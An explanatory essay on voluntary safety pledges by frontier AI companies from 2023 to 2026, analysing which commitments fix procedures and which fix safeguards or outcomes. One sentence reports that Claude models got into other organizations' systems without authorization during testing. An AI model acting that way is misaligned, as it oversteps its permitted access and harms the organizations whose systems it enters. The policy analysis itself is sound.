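# Process commitments and substantive commitments in frontier AI company pledges

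## The pledges frontier AI companies have made since 2023

Since July 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have made a series of public promises about safety. Governments asked for most of them, usually at a summit or a White House meeting, and all were voluntary. In a process commitment, a company promises to carry out a procedure, such as testing its models or publishing a policy, but decides the content itself. A substantive commitment fixes the content in advance, for instance by specifying a protection the company must keep or a level of risk it must not exceed. Most of the pledges mix the two, and much of the disagreement about their worth is about how much of each they contain.

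The promises concern "frontier AI", which is a relative term. Companies that signed a pledge in Seoul in 2024 defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, according to the archived text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A model can therefore drop out of the category without changing, once its competitors overtake it. The White House pledge of 2023 was narrower. It covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*), which, read literally, excluded every model then on sale.

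### Safety frameworks, thresholds and safeguards

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and manages severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. By the time METR compared the frameworks' contents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one.

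Most frameworks work in roughly the same way, and biological weapons are the clearest example. The company starts with a plausible route to catastrophe, in this case someone with ill intent and little training who uses a model as an expert adviser to make a working weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives meaningful help to a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help has to go beyond what the novice could have got from the tools available in 2021, so repeating what a search engine would have found that year does not count. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it carries out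 the whole job of making one, through connected equipment, with no human involved.

Companies define their capability thresholds differently. The threshold set by G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, refers to a person with only introductory experience of biology, while Microsoft sorts models into four grades of risk from low to critical. METR found no capability thresholds in three of the twelve frameworks, those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia.

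The company tests a model to learn which side of the line it falls on. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic ran "uplift trials", which measure how much access to a model improves what novices can do. It also tested whether the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

Safeguards are the protections that follow, and there are two kinds. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get out of a model. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained system, from theft. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without any protections.

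Anthropic activated stronger deployment and security safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold for these safeguards was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating ASL-3 protections* states that the company had not established whether Opus 4 had crossed this threshold. Under its policy, failing to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold was reason enough to act. Anthropic used classifiers (smaller programs that read the model's inputs and outputs) to block a narrow class of weapons-related information, and it offered rewards to outsiders who could find a way around them. It also used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's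 weights. The weight files are so large that copying them out under this limit would take a long time, and the unusual traffic would reveal the theft.

Anthropic stated openly that it had not designed these protections to withhold single, commonly available facts, such as the formula of a nerve agent, and that it could remove them if later tests showed that the model fell short of the threshold.

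OpenAI did something similar two months later with ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks. In the product's safety document, the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, the company announced that it would treat the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry and activate the matching safeguards.

By 2026 this had become an ordinary part of releasing a model. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesize a known weapon, an ability it now labelled CB-1, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It gave only vetted users direct access to the model. As a safeguard in Claude Fable 5, a widely available model, Anthropic routed requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design to a less capable model, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges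 that this meant professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their work.

In each case, the company set the threshold, judged whether its own model had reached it, and chose the protections. Safety frameworks normally work this way, which is why the wording of the promises around them matters so much.

### Who asked for the pledges and who signed them

On 21 July 2023, President Joe Biden convened Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House, where they made the first of the pledges, a set of eight voluntary commitments. The commitments, listed in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), include security testing before release, protection of unreleased model weights and a way to tell users when content is AI-generated. Biden's administration presented the commitments as a stopgap.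 It was already drafting an executive order and said it would pursue legislation.

Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the commitments a "bridge to government action". Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to Reuters' *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks*.

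Ee and O'Brien noted early on that the companies had promised to test their models but had not said how the results would affect release decisions, or whether senior managers had to see the results first. Ee and O'Brien were also unsure how much force such promises would have without legislation.

Safety frameworks, which the White House commitments had not called for, partly filled that gap. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI adopted its own later that year and Google DeepMind followed in 2024, so three companies had detailed policies before any international pledge required one, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records.

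The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea then sought similar pledges from the rest of the industry, and announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen original signatories. They included all seven companies from the White House meeting of July 2023, as well as Cohere and IBM, which had joined the American pledge that September. The other seven were xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, China's Zhipu.ai, and two organizations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Every signatory pledged to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each also pledged not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could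 not keep the risks below thresholds set beforehand.

Several supporters saw the pledge as a beginning. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, hoped the pledge would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

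Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, days before the French summit opened. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, pointed out that the additions greatly increased the Chinese presence on the list, where Zhipu had been the only Chinese company.

That made twenty signatories, and not all of them published the frameworks they had promised. METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline, and the same twelve that December. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers the other eight. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published no framework. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices but had not addressed severe risks in a framework, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The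 Seoul text sets no consequence for missing the deadline.

On 19 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the next set of company pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed, along with the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, according to TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. They promised to publish anonymized, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultural settings, with what Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes as flexibility in the choice of tools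 and evaluation methods.

The official outcome of India's AI Impact Summit no longer addressed severe risk. In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, complained that delegates had discussed loss of control, national security and child safety in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but that none of this had made it into the outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it was a good sign that the companies had committed to anything, and he hoped that binding international agreements would follow.

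Company pledges turned back to safety after a summer of security incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization during testing, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" here means AI. Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term on the same day.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories agreed to four layers of checks on their frontier models, from internal controls up to a committee of the board, and that the accord created no new regulatory requirements.

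Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that it was only "a start", whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the work as finished (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's text allows either reading, because it mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense but commits nobody to them.

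Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed all four of the pledges that governments brokered. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 and again in Seoul, but did not sign the 2026 accord. None of the four pledges carried a penalty for breaking it, and neither did the frameworks that companies published on their own. California has since passed a law requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but that requirement does not depend on the pledges.

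Companies can revise their own frameworks, which is a less familiar problem with voluntary promises than the absence of penalties, but perhaps a more important one. In December 2025, METR found that all twelve frameworks had provisions for updates, while nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. The Seoul signatories likewise kept the freedom to change their approach, provided that they explained the change in public. This flexibility is reasonable because the science of testing models is young, and a rule written in 2023 may be a poor rule by 2026. But when a company promises to have a policy and may rewrite that policy, it is hard to tell what counts as breaking the promise.

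## What separates a promise about process from a promise about substance

To judge whether a company has broken a promise, we first need to know what the promise required. A company that promises to publish a safety framework must produce a document about severe risks, but it can put almost anything it likes in the document. A promise to keep a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents commits the company to a specific safeguard.

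The promise to publish is a process commitment, and the promise about the filter is a substantive one. Substantive commitments come in two forms. In a safeguard commitment, a company promises to put in place or keep a particular protection, such as the filter or a limit on how fast data can leave its computers. In an outcome commitment, it promises to bring about or avoid a result and chooses how. It might promise that nobody will steal its model weights, or that it won't release a model that raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe above a stated figure. A company can keep one kind of promise and break the other. If the filter stays on and someone still gets a recipe for a weapon out of the model, the company has kept its safeguard commitment but broken any outcome commitment it made to prevent such misuse.

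### The rewriting test

One question separates process from substance in most cases: could the company rewrite the content tomorrow and still be keeping the promise?

A company that promises to have a published safety framework has made a promise about process. If it replaces the framework with one half as strict and publishes the new version, it has still kept its promise. A promise to keep a particular filter is about substance, because the company would break it by replacing the filter with a paragraph in the terms of use. An outcome commitment with a figure in it is also substantive, since the company would break it by doubling the figure.

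For this test, the wording of the promise has to stay the same, and the company may change only what that wording leaves up to it. A company can withdraw any voluntary promise, including the one about the filter, so if withdrawing counted as rewriting, every voluntary promise would count as a process commitment. Deleting the sentence about the filter withdraws that promise, whereas a company that has promised to have a framework can replace the framework without withdrawing its promise.

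Whether a commitment counts as substantive also depends on which promise one is testing, because one promise can be part of another. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, list protections that Anthropic committed in February 2026 to maintain regardless of what its competitors do, including classifiers, access controls and security controls. Within Anthropic's own policy, that is a substantive commitment. Under the Seoul pledge to publish a framework, the same commitment is content that Anthropic chose to include and could remove without breaking the pledge, provided it explained the change.

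### Conduct and result in international law

Lawyers have sorted obligations in a similar way for more than a century. The International Law Commission (1977), the United Nations body that drafts rules of international law, divided states' obligations into two kinds. An obligation of conduct requires a "specifically determined" action or abstention, such as passing a certain law or keeping the police out of an embassy. An obligation of result requires a state to bring about a situation but lets it choose how. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to destroy the fortifications on Heligoland, which is an obligation of conduct. European Economic Community directives imposed obligations of result, since they bound member states to an objective and left the form and means to national authorities.

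The Commission wanted the distinction because it affects when a state is in breach. If a treaty requires a state to make harmful child labour a crime, a state that has not passed the law is in breach even if no child in the country does such work. With an obligation of result, breach depends on whether the state achieved the result, and some of these obligations let the state correct an initial failure later.

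A safeguard commitment works like the child labour law. A company that switches off a promised filter has broken its word, even if nobody asks the model about nerve agents while the filter is off. An outcome commitment resembles an obligation of result. Process commitments are harder to classify. Publishing a framework is a definite act, so the Commission might have called it conduct. A promise to "assess" risks, without saying how, looks much like the United Nations Charter's requirement that states settle their disputes by "peaceful means". The Commission held that this requirement was not definite enough to create an obligation of conduct, because states choose the peaceful means themselves.

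The terms also have a second meaning, which is now more common. According to *The Distinction between Obligations de Résultat and Obligations de Moyens*, the French scholar Demogue proposed a distinction for private law at the start of the twentieth century, between guaranteeing a result and owing only due care. The International Law Commission warned in a footnote against equating its categories with those of private law, but Dupuy (1999) still found the terminology misleading. In a debate that same year, a member of the Commission called the distinction useful as doctrine but hard to put into operation, and proposed deleting it from the draft. The Commission left it out of the final articles of 2001. Mayer (2018), in *Obligations of conduct in the international law on climate change*, uses the sense closer to Demogue's, in which an obligation of conduct is a duty to make an honest endeavour,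 whatever the outcome.

A promise can be about process and still be an obligation of result. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. Under the Paris Agreement, each state must prepare and communicate a national climate plan. The court called this duty procedural and also an obligation of result, because a state that fails to produce a plan is in breach however hard it tried. Each state must also pursue measures at home to meet the aims of its plan. The court called this duty substantive but an obligation of conduct, so a state that makes its best efforts complies even if it misses its target.

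So "process" and "conduct" are different things, and so are "substance" and "result". The court added that obligations of conduct are not inherently more or less demanding than obligations of result, and that some obligations have features of both. The same seems true of companies' promises. A promise of best efforts to prevent theft of the weights may require far more work than a guarantee to publish a four-page document.

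### Three kinds of regulation

Coglianese and Lazer (2003) offer a scheme that fits the company pledges more closely. In *Management-Based Regulation*, they sorted rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in. Technology-based rules apply when the firm acts, and they specify equipment it must use or steps it must follow. Performance-based rules apply to the results. For instance, a regulator might limit workers' exposure to a chemical and let each firm decide how to stay under the limit. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage. The firm must study its own hazards and write a plan for dealing with them, but the regulator leaves much of the plan's content to the firm.

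| Stage | Type of regulation | Closest kind of company promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Management-based | Process commitment | Publish and review a safety framework |
| Acting | Technology-based | Safeguard commitment | Keep a filter on weapons-related requests |
| Output | Performance-based | Outcome commitment | Keep the risk of catastrophe below a stated figure |

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for management-based rules is strong where a regulator cannot easily measure outputs and where firms differ or their technology keeps changing. Frontier AI fits that description, which may help explain why so many pledges take this form.

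American food safety rules require meat and poultry processors to go through every stage of production, identify the hazards, and find the points at which they can control contamination. The processors themselves choose a limit for each point and write down what they will do if they exceed it. An AI company does much the same when it writes capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them.

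The food processor, however, is subject to an outside check that AI companies' voluntary pledges lack. Government inspectors may read its plan and records and take their own samples. If it ships contaminated food, it can be in violation whatever is in its plan.

Massachusetts took a lighter approach to toxic chemicals. Firms that use large quantities must write a plan to reduce them, and a state-authorized planner must certify it. But the law does not require firms to carry out their plans, and the public cannot see the plans. Coglianese and Lazer therefore treat planning and following the plan as separate duties that a regulator can impose alone or together. The same distinction applies to company pledges. A promise to follow one's own framework is stronger than a promise to have one, because it rules out ignoring the document, but it remains a process commitment as long as the company is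 free to rewrite the framework.

### Legal force, precision, conditions and ease of checking

Whether a commitment concerns process or substance is a separate question from whether it is soft or hard, in each of at least four possible senses of "soft".

Whether a promise is legally binding does not determine whether it concerns process or substance. The passage of California's law on frameworks, Senate Bill 53, that METR reproduces requires a large developer to describe how it defines thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the law lets the developer choose those thresholds. That is a legal duty about process, whereas Anthropic's voluntary undertaking to maintain its current protections is substantive. Trump was also describing force when he called the 2026 accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord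 centres on independent audits and internal controls. A promise to have controls can leave their design to the company, whether the promise binds morally, legally or not at all.

A promise can be precise and still be about process. In December 2026 the six companies that had signed the accord agreed to a set of deadlines, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. These promises are precise enough that it will be possible to check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. They are still process commitments, because the companies decide what the timeline contains and how high the minimum standards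 are.

Outcome commitments can be very vague. Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's former description of its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". This describes an outcome, but the wording doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable.

A promise this vague is a process commitment under the rewriting test if the company has reserved the right to define "acceptable". Otherwise the word keeps some meaning of its own, and the company can be wrong about whether it has kept the promise. Outsiders can argue, for example, that a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe is unacceptable on any reading. The Paris Agreement requires each state's climate plan to reflect its "highest possible ambition" and never defines the phrase, but the International Court of Justice still held that the level of ambition was not entirely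 up to the state.

Conditions determine when a promise applies. OpenAI, for example, requires robust safeguards before release only for models that reach its High threshold. A footnote formerly in Anthropic's policy let the company lower its protections if a competitor was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were therefore conditional in principle. Those commitments could still be substantive where the policy spelled out the protections. Anthropic's newer promise to publish a Risk Report, an overall assessment of the danger from its models, every three to six months is a process commitment, but it does not depend on what competitors do.

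Process commitments vary in how easily outsiders can check them. Anyone can find out online whether a company has published a framework, but outsiders can't easily see whether managers read the test results before a launch. Safeguards vary in the same way. A user can test a filter by asking forbidden questions, but no one outside the company can see the controls around the model weights.

Outcomes are often the hardest to check. Coglianese and Lazer consider this the main weakness of performance-based rules, which require the government to monitor the outputs it regulates. A small yearly chance of catastrophe is hard to monitor because a company that took too much risk but had no catastrophe looks the same as a careful one. But some outcomes are easy to check. A regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs, without a detector on the chimney.

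### Six hard cases

Under the Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, companies undertake to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and they should consider how well their protections work. The promise to assess risks is about process because the text doesn't specify a test. A company could replace a demanding trial with a short quiz and still have assessed the risks. The coding start-up Magic committed to developing detailed tests for dangerous abilities before deploying frontier coding models, so it could make the promise before the tests existed.

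A company could instead promise to run a particular test, with a stated number of novices, a stated task and outside experts to mark the results. It could not change any of those details without breaking the promise, so the rewriting test would class the promise as substantive. That is slightly awkward, since a test is a procedure. Such a promise would also cover very little, because it would fix the test but leave the release decision open. A test becomes part of a safeguard only when failing it has consequences, and here the company could run the test faithfully, get an alarming result and still launch the model.

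Setting risk thresholds is more clearly a matter of process. The Seoul signatories promised to state the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless they mitigated it, and each was to choose its own level. Under the commitments, companies should explain how they arrived at a threshold and give examples of intolerable situations, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed the threshold. The European Union's Code of Practice, a companion to its AI Act, has stricter requirements of this sort. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. A company could still set that tier far above what its model can currently do.

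In the climate opinion, the court rejected some states' argument that the content of their climate plans was theirs to define. Each new plan must go further than the last, and the plans taken together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C, so a state does not comply merely by filing a document. The duty to prepare a plan was procedural, but standards from outside the plan limited what a state could put in it. The Seoul text does not require each plan to go further than the last, and a company may publish a laxer threshold than its previous one as long as it explains why.

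The strongest-sounding clause in the Seoul pledge is a promise not to deploy a model above a threshold that the company set itself. It has the form of an outcome commitment, and it does bind the company to some extent. A company breaks the promise if it finds that its model is over the current published threshold and that it cannot bring the risk down, but releases the model anyway, even if no harm follows. But the company can raise the threshold first. It can also conclude that the model is below the threshold, because the Seoul text leaves that judgment to the companies, which go ahead only if "they assess" that the remaining risk is low enough.

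The clause mixes substance and process, because it prohibits something but lets the company set the limit and judge whether it has reached it. A meat processor also sets its own limits, but it faces an inspector and a rule against shipping contaminated food. Without similar outside checks, the value of the clause depends on how hard the company finds it to change the threshold when a launch is waiting. That may be quite hard, because publicly reversing course days before a release would look terrible and staff would know the reason. But the difficulty comes from the company's circumstances, not from the wording of the promise.

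A promise to keep a named security standard is about as substantive as promises get, but its strength depends on who defines the standard. Anthropic has promised to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections, which it first activated in May 2025, for any model that reaches the company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also defines ASL-3, so it could loosen the definition and the promise would require less without any change in wording. A fair reading is that Anthropic promised the protections as they stood when it made the promise, but an outsider would need a copy of the old definition to hold the company to that.

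RAND Security Level 4 does not have this problem. It is named after RAND, an American research organization, so Anthropic cannot redefine it. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic moved this level out of its own commitments and into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. A recommendation is not a promise, however exact the standard. Security standards can also fit both forms of substantive commitment. Williams and Freund describe Level 4 by the attacker it should defeat, a state trying to steal the weights. A promise to defeat that attacker is an outcome commitment, while a promise to install a list of controls is a safeguard commitment, which a company could keep and still lose the weights.

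Commissioning an outside audit is a process commitment, and the accord shows that such a commitment can be precise yet require little. It sets a deadline for hiring an auditor but, as Stan points out, not for completing the audit. A company that signs a contract on 30 December has therefore kept its commitment, even if no one has examined a model yet.

Audits can test substance as well as process, depending on what the auditor measures. Anthropic has a third party review each year whether it has followed its main procedural commitments. A reviewer with that task can catch a missing report, but has no reason to object to a weak safeguard that went through the proper procedure. An auditor who applied an outside technical standard could object. If a company also promised to release nothing that its auditor had rejected, the auditor would decide what the promise required, even though nobody had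 written those requirements down in advance. Such a promise would fit the definition of a substantive commitment badly, since its wording doesn't define a safe model. It would still pass the rewriting test, unless the company could hire a more lenient auditor.

A promise to match a competitor's safeguards is the oddest of the six. Under its February 2026 policy, Anthropic must try hard to catch up with a competitor when there is strong evidence that the competitor's protections work better and Anthropic could achieve the same at a comparable cost. The promise looks substantive because the competitor determines its content and Anthropic cannot rewrite it. But that content can shrink as well as grow, since the promise no longer covers a protection once every competitor has dropped it.

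Anthropic also judges for itself whether the evidence is strong and the cost comparable. Because it commits to making an effort, this is an obligation of conduct in Mayer's sense. Williams and Freund value the promise because it supports a "race to the top", and they encourage other companies to copy it. The incentive exists if at least one company leads, but if all of them made only this promise, each could wait for another to move first.

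Most of these promises mix process and substance. Who defines a promise's terms, and whether they can redefine them after the company has seen its test results, matters as much as what the promise is about. For example, a company might promise that "we will not release a model above the threshold." If the company sets the threshold, it can raise it just before launch. If a legislature or a standards body sets the threshold, the company cannot raise it, and the same sentence becomes an ordinary outcome commitment.

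## What the Seoul commitments and the 2026 White House accord bind companies to

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 have eight numbered paragraphs, which are almost entirely procedural except for one sentence at the end of paragraph IV. The White House accord of September 2026 has four "layers", also mostly procedural, with one clause about hacking that may be substantive. What these pledges rule out depends heavily on how one reads those two passages, and also on the Seoul revision clause, which lets companies change their approach if they explain why.

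### The eight Seoul paragraphs

Signatories are to manage their models' risks effectively (Outcome 1, paragraphs I to V), be accountable for doing so (Outcome 2, paragraph VI) and be appropriately transparent with outsiders (Outcome 3, paragraphs VII and VIII).

Paragraph I requires companies to assess risks at certain times but sets no test that the assessments must meet. Companies must assess a model before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The text, which AGORA reproduces in full, uses "will" for the commitment to assess and "should" for nearly everything about the quality of the assessment. For example, companies should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".

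Paragraph II follows the same pattern. Companies will set thresholds for intolerable risk and check whether a model has crossed one or is getting close. They should take advice from trusted actors such as their home governments, and the thresholds should align with international agreements those governments have joined. Of these agreements, the Biological Weapons Convention is an obvious candidate for an outside standard, but it prohibits states from making biological weapons and does not specify how much help a company's chatbot may give a novice.

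Tech Monitor noted that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds. They had not agreed on a common unit either. A company may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, existing safeguards, or the setting in which people use the model. If one company's threshold is a capability and another's is a probability, it would be hard to tell which is stricter.

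Paragraph III commits companies to "articulate" how they will identify and implement protections, including robust security controls for unreleased model weights. A company can meet this commitment by writing a clear explanation of how it will secure its weights. Any duty to secure them has to come from somewhere else in the text.

Most of paragraph IV is similar. Companies will set out the processes they intend to follow if a model reaches a threshold, including one for going ahead only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below it. In paragraph V they promise to keep investing in their ability to do all of the above, but they don't commit to a minimum amount. They also promise to "take into account" best practice and international standards, but a company can consider these and still decide against following them.

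In paragraph VI, companies promise to "adhere to" paragraphs I to V and to assign enough people and resources to do so. Those paragraphs mostly require companies to write things down, so a company can adhere to much of them by producing documents. The signatories never explicitly promise to follow their own published frameworks. A fair reader would infer that duty from paragraph VIII, which requires companies to explain how outsiders help to assess their "adherence to that framework", but it is odd that such an important promise is left to inference.

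Paragraph VII commits companies to being open about how they carry out the other commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Each company decides for itself whether an exception applies. Paragraph VIII commits companies to explaining how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and frameworks. A company that involves no outsiders can keep this commitment by saying so. The commitment still has some value, because few companies would want to publish that admission.

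### The last sentence of paragraph IV

Paragraph IV ends with the only direct prohibition in the eight paragraphs. "In the extreme", companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot apply mitigations that keep its risks below the thresholds. This prohibition got much of the attention. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the companies would not develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate.

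The word "cannot" narrows the prohibition. Suppose a model is over a company's threshold for biological weapons, and the company knows of a filter that would bring the risk down but would take three months to build. If the company launches the model without the filter, a literal reading of the prohibition would not cover the launch, because the company could have applied the mitigation. The launch would violate the release process that paragraph IV told the company to write, but readers have to infer the duty to follow that process. Most people would call the launch a breach, and they would have a good argument, since it is hard to believe that the signatories meant to prohibit a launch when safeguards are impossible but allow it when they are only unfinished. The company's lawyers could still argue from the literal reading that the launch was allowed.

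Calling the thresholds "pre-defined" also strengthens the promise. If a company tests a model, dislikes the result and raises its threshold before launch, the new threshold isn't pre-defined in any useful sense. This narrows the most obvious loophole, the company's power to change its own thresholds. But the text doesn't say by when a company must define them, so one that expects its next model to cross a threshold could still raise it before testing begins.

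The prohibition covers development as well as launches. But a company will often learn that a model is over the threshold only after training it, when there is little development left to stop. This makes the promise in paragraph II to monitor how close a model is to a threshold more important than it seems, because the company could see that a model is nearing the threshold while there is still time to stop.

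### What the revision clause allows

The preamble to the Seoul text describes the science as still evolving, so it allows companies to change their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII) to meeting Outcomes 1, 2 and 3". A company that does so must tell the public and give its reasons.

The clause allows the approaches to evolve, but not the outcomes they serve. A signatory could not cite it to justify abandoning the aim of managing risks effectively. No one has rewritten the outcomes since publication, either. The UK government's page for the commitments records only one update, made when more companies joined in February 2025.

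But the outcomes are so general that keeping them fixed protects very little, since almost any company could claim to manage risks "effectively" and to be "appropriately" transparent. It is harder to tell whether the prohibition at the end of paragraph IV is itself one of the "approaches" that may evolve.

The words in brackets allow two readings. On the broad reading, paragraphs I to VIII are the approaches, so the prohibition is one too, and a company could drop it by publishing its reasons and arguing that it manages risk effectively in some other way. On the narrow reading, the paragraphs require each company to work out its own approach, including thresholds, protections and a release process, and only those details may change. The company must still have thresholds and not exceed them.

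The narrow reading seems better, although the literal wording gives the broad reading some support and the drafters could have exempted the prohibition but did not. The clause concerns "the undersigned organisations' approaches", which fits sixteen companies with different frameworks more naturally than eight paragraphs that they all share. It also gives the evolving science as the reason for flexibility. New science might show that a company had put a threshold in the wrong place, but it could hardly show that the company should release a model whose risks it still considers intolerable. A company might reply that holding back does no good if its competitors go ahead, but that is an argument about competition, and the clause mentions only science. The dispute became more than theoretical when Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026.

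Even on the narrow reading, a company may raise a threshold and explain why. The text names nobody to decide which reading is correct, so a company that adopted the broad one would risk little beyond criticism.

### The eight practices from 2023

The revision clause covers only the numbered paragraphs, not a second set of promises in the preamble, where the signatories commit to implementing "current best practices" and list eight of them. The list repeats the eight White House commitments of July 2023 in the same order and nearly the same words, so companies such as Samsung and Zhipu, which had never signed the American pledge, took on most of its content.

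Three of the eight concern actual protections. The companies promise to invest in security for unreleased model weights, to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, and to give users a way to tell whether sound or pictures are AI-generated. The promise about AI-generated content comes closest to a safeguard commitment. A company may use a watermark or some other signal, but it can't substitute a policy document, and outsiders can check whether the signal is there. The promise is narrow, however. Ee and O'Brien noticed that the 2023 version apparently left out text, so it didn't cover AI-written disinformation. The security promise is broader but looser, since a company with poor security can truthfully claim to have invested in it.

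Four of the others are process commitments: to test models with red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), to share information, to report publicly on what models can and cannot do, and to prioritize research on risks to society. The last, to use frontier AI on the world's greatest challenges, is more an aspiration than a safety promise.

None of the eight determines when a company may release a model. In 2023 the companies did promise to release model weights "only when intended", but the text gave no guidance on when they should intend it, so companies with different release policies could all keep the promise. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that Meta let anyone download some of its most advanced models, while most other signatories were more reluctant.

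Some of the process commitments did lead to quick action. Five days after the White House meeting, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing best practices. Amazon, Meta and Inflection had made the same promise and were not among the founders. (Researchers have since scored the companies on how well they kept the 2023 commitments.)

The revision clause does not cover the eight practices, but signatories may still be able to drop them. They committed to "current" best practices, so if most of the industry stopped marking AI-generated images, a signatory could argue that the practice was no longer current.

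### The New Delhi pledges

Neither of the two company pledges made at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 deals with severe risk, though Nolan's report, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, presents both as safety commitments. The first pledge, to publish anonymized findings about how people use AI, is a process commitment because the companies decide which findings to publish. Its only fixed requirement is anonymity, which protects users' privacy.

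The second pledge is to test models in more languages and cultural settings. Vaishnaw said the aim was for AI to work effectively across languages and cultures, according to Asianet Newsable's *New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments unveiled at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Promising that result would be an outcome commitment, but the companies promised only to evaluate, so a company can keep the pledge by measuring its model's performance in Tamil even if that performance is poor.

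### The four layers of the 2026 accord

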